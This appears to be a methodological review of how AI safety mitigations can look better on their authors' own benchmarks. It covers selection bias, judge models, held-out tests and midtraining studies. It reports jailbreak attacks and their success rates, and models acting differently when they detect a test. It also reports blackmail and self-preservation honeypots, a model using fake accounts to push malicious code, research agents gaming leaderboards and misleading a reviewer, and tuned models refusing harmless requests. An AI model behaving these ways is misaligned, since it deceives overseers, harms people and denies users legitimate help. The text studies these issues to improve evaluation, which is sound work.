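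Rerunning the untreated model on the kept prompts and using the new result as the baseline fixes this error. The 72.7% baseline on OpenAI's mental-health set can't have come from a selection run, which would have given 100%, so this error doesn't explain OpenAI's result.

Re-running the model is a useful baseline only if its answers vary. Researchers often set a model to choose the most likely next word every time, and a second run then gives essentially the same answers. But the benchmark still contains the borderline prompts, and almost any retraining could lead the model to answer some of them safely. In that case, a better baseline would be a copy of the model retrained on the same amount of unrelated data.

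Automated attacks can create a similar problem. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) propose AdvSafe, a defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They train a model on 1,000 jailbreaks, each paired with an explanation of how it works and a refusal. They then test the model with requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark by other researchers, using several attacks that search for wording likely to produce a harmful answer.

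Three of these attacks, called PAIR, TAP and GCG, had succeeded between 30% and 43% of the time against the untreated model. Each succeeded 1.25% of the time against AdvSafe. But Shen and colleagues generated the attack prompts by searching for wording that worked on the untreated model, then reused them on AdvSafe. Some prompts might have stopped working after any change to the model.

The team's own attack was more successful, with a success rate of 73% before the mitigation and 18% after it. It needed an average of 9.1 turns against the treated model and 4.9 against the untreated one, which suggests that it adapted to each model as it went. Running the other three attacks from scratch against the treated model would show how much of the drop in their success rates remains. Croce and Hein's more thorough searches exposed many failures of this kind in image classifiers.

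Copying a baseline from another paper is also risky. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, studied 31 safety benchmarks and found that only 39% of the code repositories ran without modification. Two teams that repair the same code differently may get different scores for the same model, and readers could mistake the difference for an effect of the mitigation.

### Choosing the best of many versions

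Suppose a team tries ten versions of a mitigation that are all equally good. It scores each with a standard error of 3 points, which is what about 230 prompts would give at a failure rate of 30%. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the winning version will look better than it is by about:

1.54 × 3 = 4.6 points

With two versions the expected exaggeration is 1.7 points, and with a hundred it is 7.5.

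This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. In practice all ten versions usually answer the same prompts, and a set that happens to be easy helps them all equally. If half of the error variance is shared, the exaggeration falls to about 3.3 points. Real differences between versions also reduce the exaggeration. If the versions' true failure rates vary with an SD of 3 points and the errors are independent, the winner appears about 6.5 points better than average, and half of that lead is real.

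Shen and colleagues report results on public benchmarks for ten versions of AdvSafe, which differ in features such as the model that wrote the explanations and the amount of training data. The full version had an average failure rate of 6.7% across four benchmarks. Apart from two versions trained on less data, every alternative averaged about 21% or more. Selecting the luckiest of ten results could hardly produce a lead of 14 points, since the standard error on HarmBench's 400 prompts is at most 2.5 points. But readers can count only the versions that a team reports. Other researchers wrote all four benchmarks, but that doesn't remove the problem, because selecting the best of ten versions exaggerates its performance as much on an independent benchmark as on the team's own.

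Anthropic warns that frequently adjusting a mitigation against an evaluation can have much the same effect as training on it. It calls this "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people make it a target. Anthropic describes keeping three sources of data separate: the monitoring or audits that reveal a problem, a simple test that researchers build to recreate it, and the training data for the mitigation. Researchers adjust the mitigation against the simple test as often as they like, but not against the original monitoring and audits.

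The separation isn't complete. Anthropic acknowledges that results from the monitoring and audits influence training indirectly, because the company acts on them. An audit that prompted a mitigation is therefore a less independent check on the next model than on the first. The most direct way to detect exaggeration is to score the chosen version once on new prompts that weren't used to choose it. If the ten versions were equally good, its lead should disappear.

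### A judge model that favours the mitigation

An inaccurate judge model doesn't necessarily inflate a gain. If it catches a share *r* of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones, a true failure rate of *p* appears as:

measured failure rate = r × p + f × (1 − p)

The measured gain is then the true gain multiplied by (r − f), if the judge makes the same errors before and after the mitigation. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested several judges on answers to Chinese safety questions. One, Qwen3Guard, caught 45% of unsafe answers (r) and flagged 7% of safe ones (f) when borderline verdicts counted as safe. With those error rates, a true fall of 18 points in the share of unsafe answers would appear as about 7.

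Inflation occurs when the mitigation changes the judge's errors. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are unsafe both before and after a mitigation, but the judge flags 90% of them before and only 50% after. If we ignore false alarms, the measured failure rate drops from 27% to 15%, although the model is no safer.

A safety fix could come to match its authors' benchmark through a change of style. *Style Over Substance* (2026) presented the same content in different styles and found that this could reverse the verdicts of seven out of eight judges. Human annotators examined 100 reversals and confirmed that the judge was wrong in 90. In 44 of the 100, the new style had made a harmful answer sound safe. Grading instructions also seemed to matter, since two of the judges used the same model and the one with shorter instructions, which dealt only with content, was much harder to mislead.

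Researchers worry about two more specific biases in judge models. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Preference leakage is a similar bias that arises when the judge is related to the model that wrote the mitigation's training data. The two may be the same model or belong to the same family, or one may have been trained on the other's output. The treated model learns the phrasing in its training data, and the judge then gives that phrasing higher scores. The untreated model hasn't learned it, so the bias raises only the score after the mitigation.

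In a small test in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a model grading its own answers caught three of the seven that failed to comply with the task, while a larger judge from outside the group being tested caught six. The larger model may just have been a better judge, and seven answers are very few. The same study shows how an overall agreement rate can mislead. On safety risk, the original grading agreed with the author's labels 72% of the time but missed all 11 answers the author considered risky. A judge that called all 54 answers safe would have agreed 80% of the time.

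### Re-grading with a second judge

In their August 2026 paper, Shen and colleagues judged answers mainly with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. They also used a judge based on a DeepSeek model to check that AdvSafe's gains didn't depend on Llama Guard. For 252 HarmBench requests, Llama Guard rated the untreated model's answer unsafe and the treated model's answer safe. The second judge rated 246 of those treated answers safe (98%), but it agreed with both of Llama Guard's ratings for only 146 requests (58%).

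The judges' ratings therefore differ almost entirely on the untreated answers. The second judge rated at least 100 of the 252 untreated answers as safe. Shen and colleagues inspected some of the answers and concluded that the second judge mainly had a higher threshold for calling an untreated answer unsafe.

More than 58% of the improvement may have been real, because Llama Guard's labels determined which pairs of answers were in the sample. The second judge could reject changes that Llama Guard had found but couldn't add any that it had missed. Two equally accurate judges might each find 252 changes among the 400 requests but have only 146 in common. They would then agree exactly on how many answers had improved, despite disagreeing about many individual answers. Keeping only the prompts that failed creates the same kind of bias, except that it comes from chance variation in the model's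 answers rather than the judge's errors.

The 98% is inflated because it covers only 252 treated answers, all of which Llama Guard had already labelled safe. The second judge rated 88% of all 400 treated answers safe. Researchers would also need its verdicts on all 400 untreated answers to estimate the improvement under that judge.

The second judge could also be subject to preference leakage because it is related to DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote the explanations and refusals in AdvSafe's training data. Llama Guard, the main judge, comes from another company, so the judge used to check it was more closely related to the source of that data. The direction of any bias is hard to guess, though. The untreated model had itself learned from the output of an earlier DeepSeek model, so the second judge might have been lenient towards both sets of answers.

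*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a study of how translating parts of a prompt affects refusals, uses a better design. Two judges from different companies graded every response, and neither company had a model in the study. The second judge marked about a quarter more answers as unsafe than the first. But the judges' estimates of the effects on refusals differed by at most 0.6 points, and their estimates of the effects on unsafe answers differed by at most 1.1. Judges can evidently disagree about how often models fail and still give similar estimates of how much a change matters. They could also share a bias, which only careful human grading would reveal.

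### A model that recognises the test

A mitigation might also improve a score by making a model better at recognising that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of situations that it treats as real and 5% of those that it treats as tests. At first it recognises 40% of the test prompts, and after training it recognises 90%. If nothing else changes, its measured failure rate is:

before: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%

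after: 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5%

The benchmark shows a fall of 12.5 points, and users get exactly the same behaviour as before.

Models have been able to tell tests from real use for some time. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones and correctly identified existing safety evaluations as tests. More recently, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

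A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. To find cases where it does, Anthropic had a judge model score evidence from inside Mythos 5.2. The judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

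A simple experiment can measure this. peralice's LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) describes giving models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without that line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

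Fable 5.2 had also cheated only about 10% of the time on a wider set of such traps, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it still exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. A comparison based only on the traps would probably have exaggerated the improvement. The experiment took a couple of days and measured the effect of the added line in a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

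Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety evaluations with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

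When a team tests a mitigation on its own benchmark, the training data and the benchmark usually have the same purpose. Training may therefore teach the model what the benchmark measures, even if the model could already detect that it was being tested. Hsu and Arnesen didn't study mitigations, so this is only a plausible extension of their result.

It can be hard to tell afterwards why newer models do better on a safety test. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. Newer models behaved better when AISI examined them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

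To check whether a mitigation depends on the model recognizing a test, a team could run the treated and untreated models on prompts with and without signs of a test. If the mitigation works only when the signs are present, recognition is the likely cause. Making a test that looks real throughout is harder, but Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) came close in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* by simulating work inside an AI company. The models they tested couldn't reliably distinguish these simulations from real deployment.

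### What an outside author would change

None of the five problems requires the same people to have written the mitigation and the benchmark.

| Source of inflation | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Shared templates | Overlap between the test prompts and the training data |
| Keeping only failures | Selection with the untreated model and no fresh baseline |
| Choosing the best version | Repeated use of the same benchmark |
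| A favourable judge | A judge whose errors change with the mitigation |
| Recognising the test | Signs of a test that the model can learn to detect |

Common authorship makes some of these matches more likely. A team that writes both the training data and the benchmark can easily reuse its templates, and it decides which prompts to keep, which judge to use and what counts as a failure. One of the developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed between November 2025 and January 2026 had built a mental-health benchmark. Even clinicians found it hard to agree on what was harmful, so he held group discussions and several rounds of labelling to bring their judgments closer. If a team then trains a mitigation on the definition it has reached, the mitigation will overlap with the scoring rule, even if every test prompt is new. An outside team would probably have settled on a somewhat different definition.

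Outside authorship protects much less against repeated use, and a public benchmark may become less trustworthy with age. Another developer told Li and colleagues that a prompt is valid only until somebody shares it, because AI companies will soon collect it as training data. He estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes. He was the only one of the five who regularly updated his benchmark, and the others had no plans to. A third developer had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether any AI developers had adopted it. Without knowing that, a benchmark's developer can't know how many versions of a mitigation a team has tried on it.

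## What happens to alignment results when the measure changes

Researchers can look for these problems by scoring one mitigation on several measures, some close to its training data and others far from it. A general improvement should appear on all of them, while a narrow one should shrink as the prompts differ more from the training data. Several teams published comparisons like this in 2025 and 2026. These comparisons are good evidence about how scores are affected by a measure's overlap with the training data and its use in development. They are weak evidence about the effect of authorship, because the same people often wrote both the near and distant measures, or the measures differed in other ways too.

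### Training on scenarios like the test

In 2025 Anthropic published fictional scenarios in which models from several companies behaved badly. In one, a model that handles an organisation's email learns that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him to avoid being wiped. Researchers call such a scenario a honeypot because it gives the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave.

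*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to fix the problem. Its main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across honeypots about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic pretrained this model before publishing the scenarios, so it could not have learned about them from the web.

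The obvious fix was to train the model on similar scenarios. Claude generated tens of thousands of situations in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and the researchers trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined to act unethically. This helped surprisingly little. They then instructed the model that wrote the transcripts to think carefully about its values and act openly, and deleted the instruction before training. The new transcripts more often explained why the AI was declining, and training on them worked much better.

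The researchers also tried quite different training data, in which a user with an ethical dilemma asks for advice in a conversation. The AI only has to give a thoughtful answer. It has no goal of its own at stake and takes no action.

| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, AI declines | 30 million tokens (words or parts of words) | 15% |
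| Similar scenarios, AI explains its reasons | About 29 million | About 3% |
| More scenarios with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

On the honeypots alone, training on advice looks no better than training on the largest set of scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit, which they had kept out of training. Training on the scenarios didn't reduce misbehaviour on this audit, but the model trained on advice had the best overall score of those they compared. If they had published only the honeypot results, readers could not have told which fix was more general.

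Explaining the reasons greatly improved the honeypot score, but it probably doesn't account for the difference on the audit, because the largest set of scenarios also included reasons. Using distant training data wasn't enough by itself either. As the last step in preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the model still misbehaved on 19% of honeypot runs.

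Training on documents also worked, though they resembled the tests even less. In a separate experiment, training a model on texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another, training on documents about the constitution and then on well-written conversations improved results in every category of a shorter version of the audit. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, although the rewards in that experiment were for harmless behaviour.

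Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company trained on honeypot-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiments.

The advice differed from the honeypots in format but had the same purpose. To generate it, the researchers gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them (a willingness to take extreme action in its own interests) and asked for relevant principles. They also tried many versions of their datasets while watching the honeypot scores, and choosing the best may have made the lowest rates look slightly too good. That could hardly explain a fall from 22% to 1%, but the difference between 1% and 2%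 was within their margin of error.

Anthropic wrote both the honeypots and the audit, so a difference in authorship can't explain why results improved on one but not the other. The same was true of the two word lists in the English vocabulary trial.

### Midtraining on stories about AI

Midtraining comes between pretraining, when a model learns from a huge and varied collection of text, and the later training that turns it into an assistant. Some researchers suspect that models learn to misbehave partly from reading about AIs that misbehave. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice and colleagues, tested this by training models on synthetic documents about AIs that choose either the good or the bad option in a dilemma. Documents about good choices improved the models' answers to multiple-choice questions about such dilemmas, while those about bad choices made the answers worse.

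OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested whether these effects reach more realistic situations. The company made three versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini. The first trained on 230,000 of the good documents (about 340 million tokens), the second trained on the same number of bad ones, and the third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, because that might have hidden the documents' effect.

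The measures fell into three groups:

- **Multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues.** The model trained on good documents did best and the one trained on bad documents did worst, as in the original study. The differences were smaller than the roughly 15 percentage points that Tice and colleagues had found.
- **Seven tests in chat.** The good and bad documents produced similar scores on five of the seven. The good documents did better on a blackmail scenario, and the bad ones did better on a test of concern for human well-being.
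- **Tests of agents.** These covered secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks. Averaged over the tests, the three versions did not differ significantly.

The chat results also depend on the comparison. The model behaved at least as well with either kind of document as with none. If OpenAI had compared only the good documents with no documents, it would have found an improvement on some chat tests and might have credited the good examples. But stories about AIs behaving badly helped about as much. OpenAI suggests that any documents about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model.

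Tice and colleagues wrote the training documents and supplied the multiple-choice questions, while OpenAI and other researchers wrote the chat and agent tests. The two sets of tests differ both in who wrote them and in how much they overlap with the training documents, so either difference could explain the smaller effect on the chat and agent tests.

A comparison between two sets of multiple-choice questions is cleaner because Tice and colleagues supplied both. They generated several training documents for each question in one set and none for the questions in the other, which they derived from a textbook on AI safety. OpenAI found a smaller effect on the textbook questions. The likelier explanation is that these questions overlap less with the training documents, though they may also differ in difficulty.

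### A positive result for midtraining

A few weeks later, Anthropic published a much more encouraging result. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a model spec, a written description of how a model should behave and why, and then fine-tuned them on short conversations that demonstrated this behaviour. Their test put the model in charge of a company's email, which contained evidence that the model might be replaced. The model had a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data.

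The combination reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in the open model Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, also an open model. These are averages over four training runs. Fine-tuning on conversations that included the model's reasoning, without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. With much more of this fine-tuning data, Qwen3-32B's rate approached zero both with and without the documents.

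This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because the two studies differ in almost every important respect.

| | OpenAI | Li, Wichers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | About the size of o4-mini | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B |
| Documents | Stories and articles about AIs choosing well or badly | Discussions of a spec and the reasons behind it |
| Amount | About 340 million tokens | 41 million tokens in the test of different amounts of fine-tuning |
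| Later training | Mathematics, coding and reasoning | Conversations demonstrating the spec |
| Distant measures | Seven chat tests and several agent tests | Scenarios in which an email agent may be replaced |

Later training may be the most important difference. Li, Wichers and colleagues found that documents alone were far less effective than documents combined with alignment fine-tuning, and OpenAI tested documents without any such fine-tuning. The effect of documents may also fade. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), documents written to make a small model more compassionate towards animals lost their advantage after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

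The tests may matter as much. The spec in the Anthropic study included guidance on self-preservation, such as why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement, and in the test the model faced replacement. The test was therefore close to the training data in subject, though its format was very different. OpenAI's blackmail scenario, which came from the same earlier Anthropic research as that test, was one of the two chat tests on which OpenAI's midtrained models did substantially better than the one without documents. So where the two studies used similar tests, their results were in the same direction.

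Google DeepMind has come closer to an outside check of Anthropic's methods. Its interpretability team wrote a list of desirable traits and trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing a Gemini with those traits. It then fine-tuned the model on single-turn conversations, mostly about difficult advice. The team tested the result in four ways that differed from the training data:

- whether the model, acting as a therapist, endorses a client's delusions
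- whether an agent breaks rules under pressure to meet a target
- whether an email agent does harm when somebody threatens its autonomy
- whether another model can provoke it into violating a trait over five turns

Fine-tuning on conversations helped on all four tests, by amounts the team describes as mild to significant. Midtraining helped on most of them, and only after weeks of failed attempts that often damaged the model's other abilities. The team adapted its tests mainly from other people's work, which makes them more independent than a benchmark written to test this method. But it also adjusted its method using the five-turn test, so the results on the other three are better evidence that the improvement is general.

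The team did check one way shared templates could mislead it. More than 20% of its training conversations opened by validating the user's feelings, and the researchers thought this might affect how readily the model endorsed delusions. They removed those conversations and retrained the model. It then validated feelings in 20% of answers instead of 26%, and did about as well on the delusion test as before. That change is small, so the check would probably have missed a modest effect.

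### Guard models and unfamiliar prompts

Some mitigations put a guard model in front of the main model to classify each prompt as safe or unsafe. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. About 1,300 came from public datasets, and the other 145 were new.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3% (95% confidence interval 83.4% to 87.1%). It classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 percentage points, far too small to explain the difference. Young gives separate figures for nine models, and the most accurate of these on public prompts ranked fifth on new ones.

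One possible reason is that developers trained the guard models on the public prompts or close copies of them. Young considers this likely but can't prove it, since the new prompts also differ in style. The public ones often ask openly for something harmful, such as a script to hijack computers. In one of the new ones, somebody claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get access to the vendor database. That could be an attempt to trick an employee or an ordinary question. Annotators agreed closely on which of the new prompts a guard should block, but letting this one through would not be an obvious mistake.

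The mix of prompts also affects accuracy, because a guard should block 135 of the 145 new prompts, while over a third of the public ones are harmless. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B scored 51.1% on the public prompts and 24.8% on the new ones, mainly because it let through nearly all the harmless prompts in the public set. It caught only 21.8% of harmful prompts in the whole set. If it also allowed all ten harmless new prompts, it caught about 19% of the harmful new ones, so its ability to detect harm had hardly changed and the lower score is weak evidence of a failure to generalise.

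Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of harmful prompts overall but at most 36% of those in the new set, assuming all its correct answers there were on harmful prompts. Still, a high score on the new prompts doesn't necessarily mean that a guard is good, because one that blocked everything would score 93%. LlamaGuard-3-1B did best on the new prompts, with 51.0%, but it wrongly blocked about 36% of harmless prompts in the full set.

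Young wrote the new prompts and acknowledges that he may have favored attack styles that seemed likely to succeed. He had no guard model of his own to promote, but he expected guards to do worse on sophisticated attacks. Whoever writes a measure can therefore make other people's mitigations look worse than they are, just as designers can make their own mitigations look better.

### Tuning on several benchmarks at once

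The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes and received the model's scores. It could also see what the other four had tried.

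Three to five benchmarks determined the score for each failure. For every benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the method has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. Because the shares are multiplied together, a method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, whereas one that closes 30% on all three scores 30%. The agents therefore had to raise scores on every benchmark to get an overall score above zero.

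This is an extreme case of using a benchmark in development, since the agents scored roughly 150 methods for each failure. Chen and colleagues note that the best of so many scores will be too high. To find out how much of the improvement was real, they kept another benchmark for each failure that the agents never optimised for and couldn't identify.

They also gave each agent the names of the benchmarks it was trying to improve on, but not the test questions. The agent submitted a trained model, and a separate program tested it and returned only overall scores. The test data belonged to a different user account, so the operating system prevented the agents from reading it. The rules banned training on benchmark data or on text from stronger models, and another copy of Claude checked each method's code before it could run.

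For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untreated model on the held-out benchmark. If each method had been equally likely to help or harm there, the chance of all ten helping would be about one in a thousand. So a fix tuned heavily on one set of benchmarks can still work on a benchmark outside that set.

Some of the held-out benchmarks were fairly close to the ones the agents had optimised on. The researchers deliberately chose benchmarks that tested the same underlying problem in a different setting. For prompt injection, the agents optimised on text prompts, and the held-out benchmark was InjecAgent, in which a model uses software tools. But for power-seeking, it was a set of unseen games from a benchmark the agents had already optimised on, and for privacy, it was the part of a familiar benchmark that deals with European data protection law.

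#### When the agents had only one benchmark

Chen and colleagues repeated the prompt-injection experiment with a single benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the figures were 2.0% and −11.9%. The negative figure means that the treated model did worse than the untreated one.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Three teams of eight agents each optimised for a different public benchmark by other researchers (HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT). A typical agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap respectively. Each team's winning method was then tested on three benchmarks that the team hadn't used, where it changed the average score by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. For every team, one score rose and two fell.

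Most of the improvement was specific to the benchmark the agents were optimising, even though they had not written these benchmarks or seen their test questions. Repeated use of a benchmark can therefore produce a large gap between scores on it and scores on other measures, even when outsiders wrote all of them.

A single benchmark can also give high scores to methods that make a model refuse harmless requests. On HarmBench, the methods that failed a check for this closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the worst cases, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

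#### The final test

After the main runs, the researchers chose one method for each failure to test more thoroughly. They picked whichever of the leading methods on each leaderboard did best on the held-out benchmark. Because they used the benchmark to make this choice, it was no longer an independent test of the chosen method. The ten-out-of-ten result doesn't have this problem because it concerns the methods at the top of the original leaderboards.

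The final test of the chosen methods used Petri, an open-source tool that had played no part in choosing them. In Petri, one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour from another, and a judge model rates the worst of it from 1 to 10. Models treated with the chosen methods did better than the untreated model on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The improvement on the held-out benchmarks also remained when the methods were reapplied to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

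Petri is only partly an outside test. Anthropic researchers helped create it, Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, and the study used its own instructions and grading guide for each failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge. But the scenarios were new, and the agents never received a Petri score during these runs, so the results are good evidence that the improvements were not confined to the benchmarks.

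A better benchmark score didn't always mean a better audit, however. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard:

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception (lower is safer) | Prompt injection (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
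| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The methods that scored best on the benchmark were barely safer in the audit than the middling ones, if at all. On deception, a method that had slightly improved the benchmark score did worse on the audit than no mitigation. Chen and colleagues don't think eight methods are enough to establish a general pattern. The small models may also have reached the limit of how safely they can behave. But the results fit the idea that the later stages of tuning mostly improve the score and do little for behaviour outside the benchmark.

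All ten chosen methods also lowered scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. For five of them, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, so the methods passed the study's check on general ability, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance. A benchmark for deception or jailbreaks alone would not have revealed the drops.

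In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and used Petri scores to decide what to try next. The resulting model had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri was the target in this experiment, so the 65% calls for the same caution as the benchmark scores in the main study.

#### Attempts to cheat

The researchers also searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and found it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent submitted an unchanged method again in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the model reviewing its proposal. Some cases involved more than one of these.

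Resubmitting a method exploits repeated use of the benchmark, and copying its format increases overlap. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The researchers reported none of the 39 as a winning method. The detector was itself a Claude model, so the true number could be higher. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might evade it.

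### What these studies leave open about authorship

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of who wrote the measure. Most of them change overlap, whether the measure was used in development, or both. When authorship changes too, so does something else.

| Comparison | Overlap with training | Use in development | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's honeypots and its audit | Lower on the audit | Heavy on the honeypots | Same company |
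| Tice and colleagues' two sets of questions | Lower on the textbook set | Unclear | Same team |
| Those questions and OpenAI's other tests | Lower on the other tests | Unclear | Different |
| Young's public and new prompts | Probably lower on the new ones | None on the new ones | Different |
| Chen and colleagues' optimised and held-out benchmarks | Somewhat lower on the held-out ones | None on the held-out ones | Mostly outsiders for both |

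Anthropic's result and the two sets of questions are the best evidence that a gap can appear even when the author stays the same. The experiments with a single benchmark support the same conclusion for benchmarks written by outsiders. Authorship may still have an effect, but to measure it, researchers would need two benchmarks that overlap equally with the training data and that nobody used in development, with only one written by the mitigation's designers.

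Independent checks of published mitigations could supply some of this evidence, but they seem to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs from 0 to 27.8%.

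Navaie did all the coding and had a stake in the answer, because the paper proposes a code of practice that would require independent verification. The pilot also covered several kinds of alignment research, not just mitigations tested on their authors' own benchmarks. A full study with at least 30 papers and a second coder is under way.

In a separate audit of eight influential papers, Navaie scored independent verification from 0 to 2, with 1 meaning that a paper partly met the standard. The averages in his table are 0.75 to 1 in three of the four research areas and zero only for red-teaming and safety evaluation, although he describes the scores in the text as near zero in every area. Some of these papers evidently met some of his recommendations, such as releasing material that others could use to check their claims.

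The pilot probably underestimates how often anyone checks alignment research, because a new paper can't cite a replication that nobody has done yet. Researchers could get a better estimate by searching for later studies that tested the mitigations in older papers.

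## Study designs that correct for the bias

A team can learn how far its result depends on its own benchmark without waiting for a replication. It can choose from at least eight study designs, each of which deals with some causes of inflation but not others.

| Design | What it removes or exposes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed held-out benchmark | Tuning on the test, choosing the luckiest version | Resemblance between the test and the training data | Prompts that can't guide development |
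| Benchmark by outsiders, from the same definition of the failure | The designers' choice of prompts, grader and scoring rule | A definition that happens to suit the mitigation | Another team's time |
| Comparison model trained on the same format without the safety content | Gains from the format, or from any retraining | Safety content that overlaps with the test | A second training run |
| Re-run baseline | Lucky selection of prompts, differences in set-up | Anything that affects only the treated model | One more evaluation |
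| Second, unrelated judge | Errors peculiar to one judge | Errors that both judges make | Grading twice, with people to settle disputes |
| Preregistration | Choosing measures or analyses after seeing results | A poor measure chosen in advance | Planning time and less freedom |
| Prompt-level results with the robust-estimator test | Gains that come from a minority of prompts | An advantage that is equal on every prompt | Publishing detailed results, running many models |
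| Evaluation by another team | The designers' discretion in running and reporting the test | Flaws in any set-up that the other team reuses | Access to the model, and expertise |

### Sealed benchmarks and outside authors

To seal a benchmark before development begins, a team gives it to someone who isn't working on the mitigation. That person scores only the finished mitigation, and only once. Chen and colleagues did something similar with their AI agents, which could not identify the held-out benchmark.

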